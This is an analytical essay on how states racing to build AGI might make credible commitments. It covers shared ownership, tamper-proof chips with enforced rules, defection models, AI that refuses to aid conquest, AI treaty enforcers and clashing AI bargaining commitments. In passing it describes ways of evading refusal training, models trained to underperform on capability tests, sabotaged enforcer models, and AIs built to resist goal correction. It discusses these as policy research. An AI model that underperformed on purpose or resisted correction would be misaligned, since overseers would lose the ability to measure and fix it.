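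In Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more companies build AGI under their host government's rules, and people and governments around the world can buy shares. The model involves no transfer to an international body. In his main example, an American company called AGI Corp leads. Rival powers could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% each, and would get part of the profits and some votes.

The American government could still stop the company from developing or selling a dangerous model. In return for foreign investment, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

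Owning shares needn't bring much control, because a company can issue classes of shares with different voting rights. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares, which founders might hold, carry 1,000. If two shares in every thousand were special, the holders of 0.2% of the company would have two thirds of the votes. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public also includes a special class, and Mowshowitz concludes from the company's October 2026 filing that this class will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely.

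The leader has little to fear from this arrangement because it gives up little. The company keeps its models and staff, and the host government keeps its police, its regulators and most of the tax revenue. The commitment problem now falls on foreign investors, who have to trust the host.

A host could break its promise by seizing the company. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that the US government might be able to take Anthropic for much less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which the company hoped to sell shares. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" for seized property but sets few other limits on what the government can take.

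Compensation would protect an investor who wanted money. If China owned 20% of a company worth $1.4 trillion, full compensation would give it $280 billion, but China would lose its votes and its claim on future profits just when both might have become far more valuable.

The host could also leave the company in private hands and ban it from selling its best models abroad. Bostrom expects this fear to remain, and thinks China might pursue its own AGI even if it had invested heavily in American companies and was fairly confident that Washington would respect its property. He claims only that rivals would have weaker reasons to race than if the United States ran a national project or a closely held company built AGI. That seems right, though the difference may be small for a government worried about its survival.

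Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, summarises the objection that even the United States may be unable to make such promises credibly. Bostrom replies that investors still buy large amounts of American debt, which suggests they trust the country's financial commitments. But a government with AGI might not need to borrow, so today's bond market is weak evidence of whether it would respect foreign shareholders then.

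American policy in 2026 has given investors mixed signals. The government already owns 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI's head has talked about giving it 5% of OpenAI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. These stakes are consistent with Bostrom's model, which allows the host to buy shares, but the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic fits it much less well. Fortune (2026) quotes Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, warning that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading AI companies.

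Bostrom suggests writing the host's promises into treaties and giving foreign countries the keys described above, as well as keeping assets abroad. Each measure would reassure foreign investors by taking some control away from the host, so the host may have the same reasons to refuse it that a leader has to refuse a handoff.

The model's main advantages are practical. It builds on property law that courts already know how to apply, it gives wealthy and powerful people a reason to defend that law, and Algon estimates that it would take months to set up, compared with years for a project like Intelsat. That protection might satisfy a Norwegian pension fund, but probably not the Chinese government, which could own a fifth of the company and still be forbidden by the US government to use the best models.

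## Could hardware or AI systems enforce the bargain?

A Chinese government that owned a fifth of an American AI company would worry less about losing access to the best models if those models already ran on chips in China that Washington couldn't switch off. Washington would worry less about putting the models there if nobody in China could copy or alter them. Some researchers have proposed chips that would meet both conditions. Others hope that AI systems could one day judge and enforce agreements between states, which have no shared court or police force to do so.

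### Chips with rules built in

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a security system for AI chips called flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and monitors everything that goes in or out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the secret keys inside. The same mechanism can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

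The guarantee processor can sign statements about what its chip has done, and many chips can combine their records. A company could then prove that a training run stayed below an agreed limit without revealing how it trained the model. The processor can also enforce rules by blocking any computation that breaks them.

New rules would arrive as software updates. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the chips should accept an update only after every state in a small group of major states has signed it. Each update would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without a current one would stop working.

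If new rules for the chips required the former leader's signature, it would have a stronger veto than a board vote could give it, because the other members couldn't load new rules without that signature even if they controlled the building where the chips were kept. They could still deny the former leader a fair share of the benefits unless the original rules covered sharing.

Because the rules expire, a state could refuse to sign anything until the others gave in to its demands. This danger would be greatest if the state had secretly found a way to keep its own chips running. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider letting a majority extend the existing rules. But with only three signatories, two could still threaten to let the rules expire unless the third made concessions.

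The leader could also use the chips to share a model, by sending an encrypted copy that only certain chips in another country could unlock. That country could use the model in private for as long as it liked, and the leader couldn't withdraw it. But nobody there could copy the weights or remove the safeguards.

### Who gains most by breaking the agreement first?

States could use these chips in two kinds of agreement. Under a verification agreement, the chips prove what each state is doing, but nothing stops a state from breaking the rules. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie argue that verification agreements would probably be more stable.

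Their argument rests on a simple model. Two states have an agreement that is worth 1 to each of them. If one breaks it, both go back to racing. Let W be the value of winning the race, d the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the state that breaks the agreement first goes on to win. Losing is worth nothing. A state will keep the agreement when:

W × (1 − d) × p < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state will keep the agreement as long as breaking it first would give it less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, that threshold falls to 56%, so even a small head start would be tempting. With winning still worth 2, a one-in-three risk of catastrophe would raise the threshold to 75%.

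A stable agreement should give the first state to break it as small a head start as possible. Under a verification agreement, each side still has unrestricted chips and can start racing as soon as it catches the other cheating. Under a ruleset agreement, a state might find a flaw that unlocks its own chips while its rival's remain locked. It could then refuse to sign any update that would unlock the rival's chips or fix the flaw.

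A drawback of verification is that if the agreement collapses, everyone has large numbers of unrestricted chips and can immediately start the most dangerous work. Aarne and Petrie also accept that rulesets would be better than verification if a few hours of cheating could win the race or cause a catastrophe, though they don't find that scenario very plausible at present.

The model probably overstates how stable agreements are, because it assigns defeat by a rival a value of zero, the same as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this. If defeat were worth 0.3, the 74% threshold would fall to about 68%.

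With their own example values, a state with an 80% chance of winning would stay out of the agreement, although they say that such a clear leader might still join, given plausible values. Racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, to it, compared with 1 for the agreement. For it to join, the laggards would have to make the agreement at least 8% more valuable to it, or it would have to believe that the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%.

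Verification works between rivals because each can restart its own programme if the other cheats. A leader that had handed over everything would have no chips or staff, so it would learn about cheating promptly but have no way to respond. It would need rules that the chips enforce, even though such rules are riskier between equals.

### Keeping the balance of power

Aarne and Petrie list several ways to stop one state from getting too far ahead, and most of them would use the new chips.

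| Measure | Does it need the new chips? | How a state could still pull ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the computing power in each training run | Yes | Better algorithms, perhaps with AI's help |
| Limit each state's total computing power | No, tracking the chip supply could be enough | Better algorithms |
| Limit how well models may score on tests of ability | Yes | Training models to do badly on the tests, or running more copies |
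| Share the use of leading models | Yes, to prevent copying | Holding back its newest model |
| Let each side veto large training runs | Yes | Using unregistered chips |

A mutual veto would let the laggards bargain without threatening sabotage. They could refuse to approve a training run until the leader agreed to slow down or share more. But the leader would have to give up much of its advantage, and the states would have to agree on what balance to preserve.

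The leader would much prefer to offer a narrower promise, which Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee. The leader would stay ahead but promise not to threaten other states' survival, for example by not developing technology that could defeat their nuclear deterrents. Some of these technologies, such as advanced missile defence, are easy to foresee, but AI may invent others that nobody has thought to ban, and by then the laggards would be far behind. They may therefore demand a balance of power early, while they still have leverage.

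### How close is the technology?

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, but they expect a very secure one could take several years. *Demonstrating Restraint* still cited that estimate in February 2026.

The nearest commercial technology is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in a chip's memory and lets the chip prove how it is configured. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a first draft of US government guidance on using confidential computing in the cloud, was published only in May 2026. Chips that can withstand a hostile government are much harder to build. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (Ammann and Dalrymple) calls for a public research programme to develop them, modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious technology.

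*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares designs that range from software changes to custom hardware, and finds that more secure designs take longer to deploy. States might start with a cruder system in which the network card in each server enforces the guarantees, and locks, seals and cameras protect the building.

Rival states would also have to trust the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors from each bloc watch production and take one in every thousand finished chips for destructive testing. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. That is useful against a state that wants to train a large model in secret. But stealing a model might take only one compromised chip, which testing would have a one in a thousand chance of catching. Other checks would help, such as sending chips to customers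 at random so that a spy couldn't choose where a compromised chip went.

Two limits would remain even if the chips worked perfectly. A chip can't detect how people use its results, so it can't distinguish an attacker's search for software flaws from the same search by someone who wants to repair them. And a state that can make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones. No state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips today, so this would probably take long enough for others to react.

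### AI that won't help to conquer

Pledges and deposits penalize aggression. Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it very difficult or impossible. The United States might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to overpower another state, or that have them but refuse to use them, even on the government's orders. A related idea is treaty-following AI, which would be trained to obey agreements such as the UN Charter.

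Developers can't yet make a model reliably refuse. Users often get models to do what developers trained them not to do, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply remove much of that training. A government that wanted to attack would presumably have the weights. Its rivals would therefore need to know that the model could run only on chips that prevented such changes, which brings back all the difficulties of building those chips.

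The rivals would also have to be sure there was no second system. A government could show inspectors a peaceful model in one data centre while it trained another elsewhere. To rule that out, the rivals might have to track most of the powerful chips in the country.

Even an AI that refused all military work could help an aggressor. It might design a better battery or a cheaper way of making drones, which the aggressor's army could then use without further help from the AI. Banning the AI from all work with a possible military use would give up much of its benefit.

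AI systems also help to build their successors. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. They think this would be extremely hard to achieve and might be dangerous. Developers want to be able to correct an AI's goals if they turn out to be wrong, and this method would deliberately make that difficult. It could also permanently preserve a badly chosen or malicious principle.

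So a foreclosure guarantee requires a great deal from both the technology and the inspectors. Partial reassurance is more realistic. If the president could remove a rule about sovereignty only through a public process, other states would at least get some warning.

### Weapons that only defend, and penalties that happen by themselves

In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that prevent their use in an attack. A missile might fire only after its sensors had detected an enemy strike, or disable itself if it entered another country's airspace. States already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised launches, though those locks restrain individual officers rather than the government.

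Shields would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the arsenal and nobody could remove the limits. Their sensors would also have to resist deception by both sides. The owner might fake an incoming attack to unlock its weapons, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. When negotiating the conditions for firing, each side would be tempted to propose ones it secretly knew how to fake. Patell and Guest think that limits on location may be more practical, because a weapon can determine where it is more easily than who started a war.

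Aarne and Petrie suggest that an AI-controlled drone might learn the difference between attack and defence well enough to refuse to attack. They call this one of their most speculative ideas. But the owner could replace the drone's chip as soon as a war began.

Automatic degradation would punish an attack instead of preventing it. If sensors detected an American first strike, for example, a switch would cut power to important military data centres. Unlike an escrow arrangement, this would not depend on a third party having the courage to act. The states could also agree in advance how long the assets would stay locked, so that the penalty was proportionate to the offence.

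However, a false alarm could be disastrous. If the system had a 1% chance each year of triggering by mistake, there would be an 18% chance of at least one mistake in twenty years. A rival could also fake an American attack to disable the data centres just before launching its own attack. Patell and Guest note that forging a signed electronic message is probably harder than jamming one, but that fooling radar or seismic sensors may be easier than hiding an attack from them completely. And a government could build new data centres without the switch, unless building them also triggered the penalty.

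### An AI that holds the weapons

*Freeing Thucydides*, a short essay from 2026, makes a much bolder claim. Its title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake a dominant one. The essay, which describes itself as speculative and credits the idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, argues that AI could end this danger:

1. Rival states would all gain from spending less on their armed forces, but a commitment problem prevents them from disarming.
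2. Within a country, the state solves this problem by enforcing contracts. Separate states have sometimes created an enforcer above themselves, as the American states did when they formed a federal government.
3. Rival great powers have never had an institution that they would all trust with enough weapons to control them.
4. An AI system might follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can promise to do.
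5. The rivals' own AI systems could negotiate the rules, jointly train the enforcer and inspect each other's weights.
6. Political leaders would accept the result if it was better than the alternative, especially if they already relied on AI to run their armies and economies.

The essay predicts that small agreements of this kind would quickly grow into a comprehensive and permanent one. In its other scenario, one state outgrows the rest and no bargain is necessary.

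The fourth step matters most for a handoff. If an AI enforcer really kept to fixed rules, it wouldn't matter whether the people who control the receiving body changed their minds or lost office.

A reader who commented on the essay objected that the world might not last until the enforcer is built, because as the stakes rise, states that can't bear the risk of losing may fight first. The reader also asked why AI should improve cooperation faster than it increases the danger that one side takes everything. The essay concedes that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but replies that it also puts more pressure on states to negotiate. Faster change does add that pressure, but in the formal model of shifting power, both sides badly want a deal and still fail to get one.

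States would also have to trust whoever trained the enforcer. According to the essay, inspecting a model's weights doesn't reveal how it will behave, and one side could subtly sabotage a model that both had trained. But it argues that the states need only enough confidence to prefer the deal. How much confidence they need depends on what they have to lose. In the earlier example, the leader gets 70 without a deal and 80 with one, while the others get 30 without a deal and 50 with one. If a sabotaged enforcer would leave its victim with nothing, the others would accept up to a 40% chance that the leader had sabotaged it, but the leader would accept only up to a 12.5% chance that the others had.

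An AI enforcer might become dangerous even if no one sabotaged it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to conflict between people and AGI, and finds commitment problems especially likely there. He also points out that people struggle to measure what AI systems can do or interpret how they work. An AI that held the world's weapons could break its promises without punishment, as could a receiving body that had become more powerful than its members, so everyone's safety would depend on the AI's training.

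Even a perfectly obedient enforcer could serve the wrong people. If the AI systems that negotiated the deal were loyal to individual rulers instead of their countries, the rulers could divide the world among themselves and take everyone else's property. Such loyalty could make a deal easier to reach, because an autocrat who fears prison or death after losing office would gladly sign a settlement that made a coup impossible. The autocrat's subjects would never be able to undo that settlement.

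A permanent settlement would also preserve the balance of power at the time of signing, which would make the leader and the laggards disagree even more about when to sign. They could agree to renegotiate after twenty years, but then each side would start preparing for that date, and the commitment problem would return. If they never renegotiated, a mistake in the rules could last as long as the enforcer did. The essay accepts that bad goals could become permanent, and suggests only that the parties might leave some questions open if they valued flexibility.

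### When both sides commit too soon

The ability to make unbreakable commitments can also prevent a deal. DiGiovanni examines this in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving AI. In the model, two AI systems dispute a resource. Before they negotiate, each can bind itself to a way of bargaining, such as never accepting less than half. If their commitments are incompatible, they can't agree, and each does whatever it planned to do without a deal, which may be to fight.

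In the earlier example, a handoff creates a total of 130, against 100 without one. Suppose the leader's AI commits to accepting no less than 90, while the laggards' AI commits to no less than 50. Either demand alone would leave the other side better off than no deal. But together they come to 140, so the handoff fails and the two sides lose the extra 30 they could have shared. Human negotiators could back down at the last minute, but the AIs' commitments make that impossible.

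Each side has a reason to commit early, because the other may then have to accept what is left. DiGiovanni points out that a system might even stop listening to its rival for a while, to show that the rival's early commitment can't influence it. This is risky because the rival may be doing the same, and their commitments could then clash. The model assumes that all commitments are believable and that neither side has private information, so the clash can happen without lies or bluffs.

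The systems could avoid it by making their commitments conditional. For instance, both could agree that if their demands add up to more than is available, each will give up half of the excess. The leader would then get 85 and the laggards 45. But such a crude rule encourages exaggeration. If the laggards raised their demand from 50 to 60, they would get 50 and the leader 80. A better rule would have to remove that incentive, and both sides would have to adopt it before either made a rigid demand.

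Developers' good intentions might not be enough. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that even broadly aligned AI systems could develop different goals and lose a great deal through failed bargaining.

### Would any of this arrive in time?

In the hypothetical timeline of the two windows, the laggards lose their leverage at month 18 and lock-in comes at month 30. If fully secure chips took four years, they would arrive 18 months after lock-in. A cruder system of seals, cameras and modified network cards might be ready within a year, while both sides still had something to bargain with. It could support modest promises to limit training runs or to let the laggards use an older model whose loss the leader could tolerate.

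An AI enforcer would probably come too late to make a first handoff possible. An AI able to control the armed forces of several great powers would have to be very advanced, and the state that built it might no longer need a bargain. Giving it the weapons would also be a larger handoff than the one it was meant to make safe, because the leader would have to trust it before it had enforced anything. An AI enforcer could help if several states developed AI that advanced at about the same time, or if they had already pooled control and wanted to protect the arrangement from their successors. Defence-only weapons and automatic penalties would also have to come later, since states would need years of inspections to trust them.

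The new chips might let a leader prove that it has kept no copy of its model's weights, which nothing else in this area can do. If the leader had trained the model entirely on chips that never release the weights unencrypted, the chips' records could show where every copy had gone. But this works only for models that have never run on ordinary chips, so a leader that wanted to make a believable handoff later would have to install the new chips before training the model.
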